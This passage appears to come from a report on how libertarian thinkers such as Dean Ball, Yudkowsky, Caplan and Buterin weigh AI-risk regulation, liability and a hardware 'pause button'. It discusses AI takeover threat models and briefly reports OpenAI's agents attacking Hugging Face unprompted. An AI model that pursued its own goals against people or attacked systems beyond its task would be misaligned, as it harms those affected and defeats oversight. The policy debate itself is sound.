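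The new model can't be the whole explanation. It came out before Newsom's veto, and Ball still criticised the bill afterwards. He later said he had been a little too optimistic about the method behind o1, yet he went on supporting SB 53. The model probably mattered because Ball had always wanted government to wait until the problem was clearer, and faster progress meant that would happen sooner.

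SB 53 was also closer to Ball's views than SB 1047 had been. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 1047 would have held large companies liable for catastrophic harms, while SB 53 concentrated on transparency. That removed one of his main remaining objections. He supported SB 53 even though it kept the computing threshold, "despite my best efforts", as he put it. He gave some ground, but his views changed less than his support for the bill might suggest.

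It is harder to judge how much his contacts with safety advocates influenced him. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said SB 1047 had become a litmus test for belonging to the AI safety community, and Ball had failed it. The bill's defeat may have made it easier for the two sides to talk. But Ball did not adopt the safety advocates' fear of extinction, which suggests they had not converted him to their whole outlook. In the interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, but called the odds of a model going rogue "quite low".

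Ball defended that scepticism in the comments under the 2026 essay on Hyperdimensional, replying to a reader he addressed as Congressman Beyer. He argued that researchers had made more progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) than many expected. He also expected companies to limit what each AI system knows, because a chip factory, for example, would not let its data reach a rival. And he thought greater intelligence helps a lot in solving practical problems, but not without limit. He made an exception for biology, where he found it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity.

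Two later developments shaped Ball's 2026 argument more than his 2025 change of mind did. In February 2026 he published two essays on AI systems that automate AI research, the second subtitled "What is the policymaker to do?" Then came a dispute involving the Department of War. In his essay *2023*, written in the weeks after the dispute, Ball said the government's actions confirmed fears about the state that he had first considered seriously on walks around Stanford three years earlier.

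### Regulatory capture, "closet Democrat", "closet EA"

Ball expected readers to suspect a hidden motive, and he ended "Before Leviathan Wakes" by denying that he was secretly pursuing regulatory capture, or that he was a "closet Democrat" or a "closet EA". He did not say who had made the charges. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. Many of its members work on AI risk.

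The Democrat charge is the weakest, since Ball had worked for Trump and considers the progressive project from Woodrow Wilson onwards a mistake. The EA charge is slightly stronger, because he advises METR, whose independence Sacks would question in September, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He lists both roles openly on his website, however. The roles also give the capture charge some support, because a law that relied on outside verifiers would create work for such organisations. Ball therefore had some stake in that kind of law, though a small one compared with Musk's in xAI.

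One reader made the capture charge in the comments, arguing that controlling AI is really controlling information, and that Ball's "modest regulations" serve Anthropic's wish to be the gatekeeper by threatening open models. The accusation is odd because Ball entered the field to defend open source, but the reader's argument was about the effect of his rules and didn't depend on his intent. Another reader praised the essay but doubted that any government could do much about such risks before a disaster forced it to act. A third agreed so strongly that they wrote that their head hurt from nodding. People who comment on a newsletter are mostly its admirers, so these replies are weak evidence of what libertarians in general think.

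In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replied to a post by Ball, whom he knows personally and whose motives he did not question. He argued that independent verifiers would need licences, access to company secrets, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, so the state would become involved again through them. He also argued that companies would pay the verifiers that judged them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. Verifiers would examine whole systems, he wrote, although the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them.

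Stout proposed instead to monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks make on new customers, and to spread defensive AI as widely as possible. He conceded that some risks were hard to dismiss. Of the published responses, his is the most encouraging sign that a trusted messenger can change a free-market argument, because he was arguing about which precautions to take. But Stout may have believed in the risks already, so Ball can't take all the credit.

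### The job at OpenAI

Ball had no AI company's interests to protect until he joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026. In June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He said he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution, and praised OpenAI's record of breakthroughs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) welcomed the move as good for American leadership. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks links between government and industry, listed the job as an industry affiliation.

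Ball took the essential step, supporting SB 53, nine months before the announcement, which counts against reading his spring essay as a job application. He had also spent the weeks around the Department of War dispute defending Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The design of his proposal is more open to suspicion than its timing. A large lab can easily afford certification, and a safe harbour from lawsuits would be worth most to the companies with the most to lose. These are reasons to examine any safe harbour closely, whoever proposes it.

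His statements after June deserve less weight than his earlier ones. On 26 June, after he had accepted the job but before he started, Ball complained in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become compulsory licensing. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. In passages that Willison (2026) quoted, he added that labs have only a few months after a release to earn back their costs, and that no one builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved customers.

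All this fits his earlier prediction that the state would step in clumsily, and a libertarian could credit him for that. His future employer would also have wanted him to make that prediction.

In August, Ball (2026) went further in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, writing that people must be open to risks that don't begin with malicious humans. He cited the Hugging Face attack but didn't mention that the agents were OpenAI's own. He wrote that people were right to worry about what superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control might mean for their institutions and their lives, a kind of danger he had left out of his definition of catastrophic risk in the spring. He also rejected the idea that decentralisation solves every problem, a notable concession from a defender of open source. He still ranked concentrated power as the largest long-run risk, and wanted collective action on a "small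 but serious category of risks" to be as narrow as possible.

A later issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter summed up Ball's view as being against "handing off the future to AIs". By then Ball was employed by a frontier lab, though a warning about uncontrolled AI would not obviously please such an employer.

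## Libertarians in the rationalist community

Dean Ball asked libertarians to take AI-assisted weapons seriously but doubted that an AI would turn on people by itself. The rationalists have argued for about twenty years that it probably would. They are a loose community of people who try to think more clearly using probability theory and research on cognitive bias, and many of them met through the website LessWrong. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, as one of the community's central figures. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s.

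Libertarians are a noticeable minority among the rationalists who campaign for AI rules. Many rationalists work in software and read a lot of economics, and they are used to asking what a system rewards instead of what the people in it intend. That habit probably explains why they are suspicious of both well-intentioned government programmes and machines that have learned to maximise a score.

### What they believe and what they asked for

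In 2011, twelve years before he asked for any law, Yudkowsky wrote about his politics in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine. He sometimes called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian", and also a minarchist, someone who wants the state to do very little. He thought that about 90% of bright policy ideas are botched or have side effects nobody considered, and that most do more harm than good. He wrote that he wouldn't be a libertarian in a world where politicians were honest and policies did what they promised. His objection to government therefore rested on a factual belief that evidence could change.

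In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He had one day to write the article. The airstrike remark became its best-known part, and opponents often misquoted it as a call for people to bomb data centres.

He defended the proposal to libertarians in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and accepts that a treaty on AI would also rest on force. But he thinks lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules and avoid it. He expected his "fellow old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" to roll their eyes at this. (Robert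 Heinlein wrote science fiction that many libertarians love.)

Yudkowsky's general rule would suit most of these libertarians. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he would let cities and countries try different laws and let people choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it needs a treaty. He puts superhuman AI in this last group, and wants the chips that train and run large AI models gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

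One reader objected in the comments that states also use force unpredictably, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge, which is a long-standing libertarian complaint. Yudkowsky had claimed predictability only for well-run states, and not every country that would have to enforce his treaty is well run.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander asked for much less. Both supported California's SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building larger models. Mowshowitz shows his politics mainly through his causes. He founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. Alexander fits the tech-libertarian label less well. He once wrote a long FAQ against libertarianism, objecting to the idea that a libertarian must oppose everything the state does. But he later described his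 own position as something like left-libertarianism.

Alexander and Mowshowitz both recommended to general readers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. But they were much less certain of its main premise, according to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*. The reviewer was more critical, arguing that the "draconian" chip monitoring the book proposes follows only from a very specific set of beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can counter.

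### Why a libertarian would want regulation to slow things down

In 2023 a libertarian member of LessWrong set out an argument for AI regulation that many others there had taken for granted. Libertarians who judge policies by their results dislike regulation because it makes research and business more expensive and so slows progress. But if they expect progress in AI to kill everyone within a few decades, they have reason to support regulation that slows it. They needn't believe that officials will choose good safety tests or understand the technology, because they only want to give researchers time to solve the technical problem.

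Supporting government intervention on AI is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2011 view that governments botch nine ideas out of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 2% chance of surviving advanced AI without intervention. A policy has a 10% chance of working, which would raise the chance of survival to 40%, and a 90% chance of failing, which would reduce it to zero. Overall, the policy raises the chance of survival from 2% to 4%. But if humanity has a 90% chance without intervention, the same policy would cut that to 10%, even if it guaranteed survival whenever it worked. A libertarian who thinks disaster is unlikely can therefore accept this reasoning and still oppose the policy.

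A footnote to the LessWrong argument gives a counterexample in which even a pessimist might oppose intervention. In this scenario, government action delays advanced AI by ten years and doubles the chance that somebody controls it, but also makes authoritarian rule likely.

| | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Time until advanced AI | 10 years | 20 years |
| Nobody controls the AI, and it destroys everything people value | 90% | 80% |
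| Somebody controls it, under an authoritarian government | 0% | 15% |
| Somebody controls it, and the outcome is good | 10% | 5% |

Intervention gives a 20% chance of controlling the AI, but three quarters of those worlds are authoritarian, which leaves a 5% chance of a good outcome. If only half of them were authoritarian, the chance would be 10%, the same as without intervention. The result also depends on how much an authoritarian future is worth. Someone who values it at more than a third of a good outcome should still prefer to intervene, because at exactly a third, intervention is worth 5% plus a third of 15%, which equals the 10% without it.

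Rationalists disagree about that value. Maxwell Tabarrok's free-market critique on LessWrong, *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), drew a comment saying that extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that advanced AI itself increases the risk of it, and that he supported a pause partly for that reason. If he is right, the zero in the table's first column is too low, and the case for intervention is stronger.

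Tabarrok argued in the comments that companies are better than governments at weighing future costs. A retiring farmer won't ruin his soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician nearing the end of his term has no such incentive. The argument works for soil because a buyer can inspect it, but it works poorly for a small chance of killing everyone, which would lower a company's share price only if investors noticed the risk and believed it was real.

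Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Tabarrok was explaining the flaws of government to people who already knew them. He himself thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, so he wanted rules that are hard to capture, such as a duty to tell the public what a company's internal systems can do. He also thought a pause was attractive because it is simple, while a more nuanced rule gives companies more to bend. A libertarian could reasonably prefer a simple pause to a complex licensing scheme for a similar reason, since Yandle's "bootleggers", the businesses that profit from regulation, work through its details.

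The sharpest objection came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes the danger seriously. He quoted a colleague's advice that people who think everything is doomed should avoid messing anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so in most futures where it survives, they were too pessimistic. A botched intervention does the most damage in those futures. Ngo thought the rules that the most pessimistic people wanted had a significant chance of leading to catastrophe through totalitarianism, or through governments handling AI worse than companies would. The advice is less persuasive when pessimists have a policy that would greatly improve what they see as slim chances of survival, as in the 2% example above.

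Matthew Barnett, another commenter, noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would otherwise prevent most deaths, he argued, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of disaster by at least 0.7 percentage points to be justified. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by more than ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10% and didn't see how a pause could reduce it by that much.

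### Apocalypse insurance

In November 2023 Soares addressed libertarians in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He began with the example of a neighbour whose factory spreads lead dust. Many libertarians would let the factory run as long as its owner paid for the damage and had insurance in case the damage exceeded his wealth. Ordinary insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Soares therefore argued that an AI company that wants to risk everyone's lives should pay everyone in advance, at a price they would accept, just as an airline might owe a tiny sum to people who live under its flight path. A company that couldn't afford this should stop. He wanted people to enforce the rule by refusing to trade with companies that didn't pay, but he didn't think the world was organised enough to do so. He had come to favour a state-enforced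 shutdown only as a last resort, after years of technical research had not succeeded.

Commenters mostly objected to the price. One took an estimate by superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) of a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and calculated a premium of about $100 billion a year. The same commenter noted a loophole that would let a company pay by promising humanity another 1% of the universe once it had built a superintelligence, which would change nothing today. Others pointed out that no objective probability exists to set the premium, and that one rich person who refused to accept the risk at any price could make a company uninsurable.

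The objections from libertarian principle are harder to answer, because better forecasting wouldn't remove them. A reader who wanted government limited to a few clear tasks objected that the scheme punishes companies for harm that somebody expects them to cause, and gives lawmakers wide discretion over how much. Another quoted the libertarian theorist Murray Rothbard, who held that force is justified only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", since otherwise "all manner of tyranny becomes excusable". That reader counted this against Rothbard's theory and thought that a serious risk of killing everyone plainly violates people's rights. But a libertarian who agrees with Rothbard could accept Soares's whole account of the danger and still reject the premium.

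Soares replied that he wanted to establish that risking other people's property without being able to pay for it is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and had not meant to offer a workable policy. His argument shows that concern about AI fits with free-market principles, but not that the risk is large, which is what most free-market critics dispute.

### Hanson and Caplan

Two economists at George Mason University are probably the critics best known to both rationalists and libertarians. One of them, Robin Hanson, shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, and in 2008 they debated at length whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overpowered everyone else. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expects many companies to run many AIs, with law and competition keeping them in order, much as they do with businesses now.

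Yet in 2023 Hanson proposed a rule of his own, which he called foom liability ("foom" is a nickname for an AI's sudden self-improvement). If an AI caused some ordinary harm in a way that resembled the feared takeover, its owners would owe extra damages. The rule lets companies proceed and makes them pay only after something has gone wrong, so a sceptic can support it without giving up much. Like any liability rule, it can't help if the first failure kills everyone. A commenter was surprised that Soares hadn't mentioned Hanson's proposal.

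Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, bet against Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. He called Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful".

The bet reveals less about Caplan's view of AI than it seems to. He described it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. If he could otherwise earn 2%, his $100 would grow to about $129, so the bet would be worth taking if he put the chance of doom below roughly 35%. People with very different views of AI could therefore have accepted his side.

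Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even less informative. He commented under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that a computer would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Trump would not win the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to keep the world going.

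Nine years later, Caplan (2026) offered the same terms to Greg Colburn, another pessimist, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colburn received $250 and will owe an inflation-adjusted $500, an interest rate of at least 19% a year. Caplan granted that AI had developed much faster than most people expected since 2017, but he still scoffed at extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

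He also noted that he had never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. It is fair to question their sincerity on this basis, but most of them have a good reason not to borrow. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% still sees a 50% chance of spending old age in debt.

### Reason's review

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the February/March 2026 issue of *Reason*. In the review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, he objected first to their remedy. They would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, make AI research a crime, and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. They say this would make little difference to most people's lives. Chilson called that "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

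Chilson then argued that the book's definition of intelligence assumes its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, so anything intelligent enough must by definition shape the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. He wrote that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans rely on traditional software that people can inspect.

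The distinction between predicting and steering is sound, but his account of AI agents was wrong. Companies were already training language models to plan and carry out long tasks, and the models themselves did much of the planning. A few months after the review, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted. The attack makes it hard to argue that such systems can't pursue goals, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

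Chilson's most libertarian argument is that markets, like AI, predict and steer, and nobody fully understands or controls them, yet they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. He expects markets, societies and ecosystems to constrain even a superintelligent AI, which would face the same unpredictable reactions that defeat human planners.

Friedrich Hayek's readers will recognise this. It is a good reason to doubt that any AI could plan the world in detail, but a weaker reason to think that people would be safe. Markets serve people because people do the buying and selling, and even a very robust economic order can have no place for them. In the thread under Soares's post, one commenter described AIs that gradually outbid humans for every resource while following all the market's rules.

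Chilson criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's community and its effects, rather than accusing the two men of wanting to profit. That accusation would have been difficult to make. They had a book to sell and run an institute that depends on donations, and Alexander and Mowshowitz have paying subscribers, but none of them owns an AI company that a rule would protect. Chilson noted the overlap between rationalists and effective altruists, which had made Yudkowsky's ideas influential among philanthropists from the technology industry. He also argued that talk of inevitable extinction makes people more willing to hand power to governments and established firms. This argument is close to Yandle's theory, except that the Baptists here help the bootleggers unintentionally.

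The charge about the community has some force. Yudkowsky taught many of the others to think about AI, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence. But many members disagreed. The community produced Ngo's objections, Barnett's arithmetic and Asterisk's review, and Alexander and Mowshowitz didn't adopt the book's certainty.

A libertarian must be unusually frightened to ask for regulation, because his politics oppose it. His endorsement is good evidence of how much danger he sees, but weaker evidence that he is right. Chilson didn't question Yudkowsky's sincerity, but Caplan implied in his remark about borrowing that pessimists don't fully believe their own warnings.

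### Thiel goes the other way

Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who described his libertarianism in a 2009 Cato Unbound essay, heard the case for AI risk earlier and more directly than most free-market figures. He was among the largest early donors to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders met him through one of the institute's events.

Thiel later turned against the people making it. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, according to press reports, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Thiel doesn't deny that technology can be dangerous, but he fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a world government that would be worse than the dangers it promised to prevent. In terms of the table above, he gives authoritarian futures a value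 so far below zero that no estimate of the chance of extinction would easily outweigh it.

Thiel's change of side is striking because he had funded the institute's early work, but it should carry less weight because he has a financial interest in AI. His venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in OpenAI, and Palantir, which he co-founded, sells AI software to governments.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

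Yudkowsky's own example of his influence involves politicians who asked what he thought of their proposal for a national ban on new data centres until sensible regulations existed. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country, and they later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he wrote that his words "plausibly had any effect whatsoever", and that politicians had turned out more sensible than angry libertarian literature had led him to believe. His account is the only evidence for this, and politicians who propose such a ban probably did not oppose regulation to begin with.

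There is less evidence of rationalist influence among free-market thinkers. Scott Sumner, a free-market economist, wrote in the comments on Caplan's 2017 post that he agreed the threat was real, but he didn't say who had convinced him. Dean Ball has partly credited the people behind SB 1047 for his change of mind, but he kept his doubts about rogue AI. No well-known libertarian appears to have said publicly that Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz or Alexander persuaded them to support AI rules.

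Sam Altman has given Yudkowsky the clearest public credit, saying that Yudkowsky got him interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Altman later co-founded and built OpenAI.

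## Vitalik Buterin and defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin shares much of Peter Thiel's fear of concentrated power, but he also thinks AI could kill everyone. In January 2025 he described a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing for a year or two.

Buterin was 19 when he created Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) called the second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep, so that no bank or company controls it. Roberts (2026) reported that Buterin wants Ethereum to serve "a more free and open internet". Crypto libertarians distrust large firms almost as much as states, and they had reason to count him as one of their own long before he wrote about AI. He describes his outlook on technology as a "sub-species of techno-libertarianism", but a more pragmatic one that would accept some government intervention now to prevent "much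 worse un-freedom tomorrow".

### An exception to optimism

In November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and markets, Buterin responded with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with much of the manifesto, arguing that delaying technology does great harm, that the gains from medicine and sanitation have outweighed even the losses of the world wars, and that the FDA approves medicines far too slowly.

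He made an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that could surpass human minds. He argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and that people use those resources and might threaten it. He called this speculative but noted that the argument had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. On the day he published the essay, he put his probability of doom at about 10%, and a later list of public estimates gives 12%.

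Buterin's other fear is already common among libertarians. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that the same technology would let 500 people rule a country, using surveillance to find dissidents and an army of robots that would never refuse an order.

Buterin's alternative, d/acc, is a play on e/acc (effective accelerationism), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves than to attack others, especially those that work without a central authority. His examples include air filters, vaccines with published recipes, secure operating systems, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users from different political camps approve them.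 His model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easy to defend and helped it keep a weak central government. He argues that where attack is easy, people end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them.

Many free-market writers, including Robin Hanson, expect competition to keep AI safe. Buterin had tried to maintain a balance among competitors on Ethereum, whose community works to stop any single program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but he stressed that this took deliberate effort. He expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and outpace the rest. Ethereum is a small example, and its effort partly worked, but few critics of the competition argument have tried to maintain such a balance themselves.

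Buterin also asked his followers on social media whether they would prefer one group to have a monopoly on advanced AI for ten years, or everyone to wait ten years. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, his followers are not typical, and respondents could not reject both options. Still, the results suggested to him that licensing proposals like Sam Altman's had met such resistance because they restrict AI to a few developers. He wondered whether people might prefer a ban on the most advanced research, with compulsory open source for everything else.

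### What he would regulate

The 2023 essay relies on problems such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer, which people fixed after living with them for years, but nobody could fix extinction afterwards. The AI safety community raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. If superintelligence was only a few years away, they said, there was no time to build all these defences, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He conceded that he had proposed no specific way to do that. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he set out which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years off.

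Buterin began with SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom had vetoed three months earlier. He rejected the charge that it threatened open source, because its cost thresholds covered only the most expensive models. He thought even Llama 3, Meta's free model, probably fell below them. His objection was that the bill fitted the technology of 2024 too closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a nearly state-of-the-art model for $6 million, well below the bill's $100 million threshold, and newer models such as o1 were moving costs from training to use. His objection resembles Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored smaller models. Buterin added that militaries are the most likely culprits in a catastrophe, and that governments exempt them from safety rules by default. He didn't say in the essay whether he would have signed the bill.

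Liability was Buterin's first choice. It doesn't depend on what a model cost to train, and economists with libertarian leanings often support it for that reason. He considered four groups that could be held liable for damage an AI does. All the entries in the table are his except the last difficulty.

| Who would pay | Why | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide what the AI does, so they would want tools that stay under their direction | Some are anonymous or could not pay for a catastrophe |
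| Deployers, who offer the AI as a service | They have money and influence over safety | Hard to apply to open-source models |
| Developers | The same | The same |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Everyone would have a reason to secure computers and laboratories | The victims of the attack would have to pay for it |

Buterin preferred to put liability as close to the user as possible, because developers who fear lawsuits may respond by closing their models or spying on customers. He answered the objection that users are too poor to sue by arguing that the average customer of an AI company is not, and would demand products that don't expose it to lawsuits. This approach works for ordinary damage but does little about Dean Ball's hypothetical $5 trillion cyberattack, which would bankrupt both the customer and the developer.

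Buterin suggested something like a tax on control for developers and deployers. A company could release a model it does not control, or keep control and use a fifth of it for public purposes. An open-source developer would owe less than one who keeps a model on its own servers, which addresses the main worry of SB 1047's free-market critics. He left open how to measure a fifth of control.

### The pause button

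If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years. He would use it if there were warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. The cut would give people time to prepare, and he thought a year of wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

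Governments could do this by registering AI hardware and checking where it is. He also sketched a cryptographic method:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, the hardware needs a digital signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. The signatures apply to all such hardware at once, so nobody can authorise one company's machines and refuse another's.
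4. If any of the three bodies withholds its signature, all the hardware stops when the week runs out.

The design meets several libertarian objections to regulation. Developers don't need permission to train a particular model, and they lose little until someone uses the button. An army can't easily get an exemption, because the control is in the hardware, not in a law that officials can waive. Buterin also expected the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to ordinary laptops.

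Requiring all three signatures lets any one body shut down the machines by refusing to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that each body independently has a 2% chance each year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a diplomatic quarrel, and a 50% chance of refusing in a real emergency. The chance of a needless shutdown is then about 6% a year, and the chance that a real emergency leads to a shutdown is 87.5%. If two signatures were enough, those chances would fall to about 0.1% and 50%. Buterin's choice makes sense for someone who thinks a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm. A free-market reader who doubts the danger would prefer the two-signature rule.

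In 2023 Buterin had complained of plans "that involve giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Three bodies that can shut down the world's data centres are also a small group, but their power is narrower because they can only stop everyone, not build anything or favour anyone. A state that pressured them into a shutdown would also lose its own AI. But a country with hardly any AI would lose very little, so the choice of the three bodies would matter a great deal.

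He called both measures temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The pause would therefore help only if people used it to build the defences.

### The gift and the distancing

Buterin's connection with organised AI safety began partly by accident. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all their coins. He believed they wanted to advertise that he owned them. The coins were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper, and he hurried to get rid of them before the bubble burst. He destroyed about 410 trillion of his roughly 500 trillion coins and sold some of the others to pay for donations. He also gave coins to a medical charity for India and to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter two years later. He expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from its share,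 according to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*, but it raised about $500 million.

By March 2026, people on X were using the gift to link Buterin to the institute's political campaigns. He replied that he had supported a different plan, which covered biological, nuclear and AI risks as well as work to promote peace and improve public knowledge. The institute had since turned to cultural and political action, citing the approach of human-level AI and the big AI companies' lobbying budgets.

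Buterin feared that big-money political campaigns could produce "both authoritarian and fragile" solutions, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He thought people could easily get around guardrails that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and that governments might then ban open-source models or put one approved company in charge of AI. He pointed instead to about $40 million he had recently committed to funding secure hardware and systems for privacy and cybersecurity.

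Buterin rejected the institute's methods but not its worry about AI. However, his own pause button would need chip makers and governments worldwide to agree, against the wishes of some of the richest companies. He wrote in 2025 that countries should do "the hard work" of cooperating on equal terms. They seem unlikely to start without the kind of political pressure he now distrusted.

Critics on X accused him of keeping bad company, which is a weaker charge than profiteering. Someone looking for a financial motive could point out that d/acc recommends blockchains and the cryptography that Ethereum relies on. But the link to his rules is slight, because the signatures could appear on a blockchain "if desired" and the liability rules don't involve one.

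In December 2026, in an essay answering Scott Alexander, Buterin objected to "Plan C", a proposal from the safety side for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead over the others. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he instead wanted open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. He had held much the same position for three years, so he is unlikely to have adjusted it to please either camp.

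### What his audience took up

Buterin's first essay had a friendly reception. Unchained, a cryptocurrency outlet, accused both accelerationists and AI pessimists of leading towards authoritarianism, and called d/acc "far more nuanced" than the positions Buterin was answering. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised him for combining ideas that people often think are in conflict. According to the summary of Buterin's later interview with 80,000 Hours, both camps found the essay basically reasonable, though podcasters have an interest in presenting their guests that way.

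His vocabulary spread quickly. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, ran a "def/acc" programme that 80,000 Hours advertised alongside the interview. It paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. In November 2024, Ethereum's Devcon conference held a day on the subject, and Hanson, who had long doubted the case for AI doom, joined Buterin and the economist Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). A research group adopted the name to examine the idea critically (d/acc research group, *Introduction*). There is also a podcast, whose first episode was In The Clouds' *d/acc One Year Later*.

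His proposals for regulation seem to have spread much less widely. He published them two months after Devcon, so the conference could not have adopted them. But after a 2025 Ethereum conference in Argentina, the wallet company imToken was still telling customers that d/acc is "not about hitting the brakes". Buterin had already described a way to stop up to 99% of the world's AI computing. He had also complained that some people who called themselves d/acc said their focus was "OFFENSE", and that others who were excited about decentralised AI paid too little attention to defence.

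### A programme or a bill

Buterin saw why his message might appeal to engineers more than a warning would. He wrote in 2023 that the safety movement's main message to AI developers seemed to be "you should just stop". Accelerationists told developers they were already heroes. Buterin told them to build and make money but to choose more carefully what they built, advice a libertarian could accept without trusting government officials.

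SB 1047, which Elon Musk and Scott Wiener's other allies supported, was harder for free-market readers to accept than d/acc. It had a fixed text, a Democratic author and penalties, and they had to accept or reject all of it. Most of the free-market investors who took a public position opposed it. Supporters of d/acc could back air filters and secure phones and ignore the liability rules, so the label's popularity is weak evidence of how many of them would accept a limit on AI.

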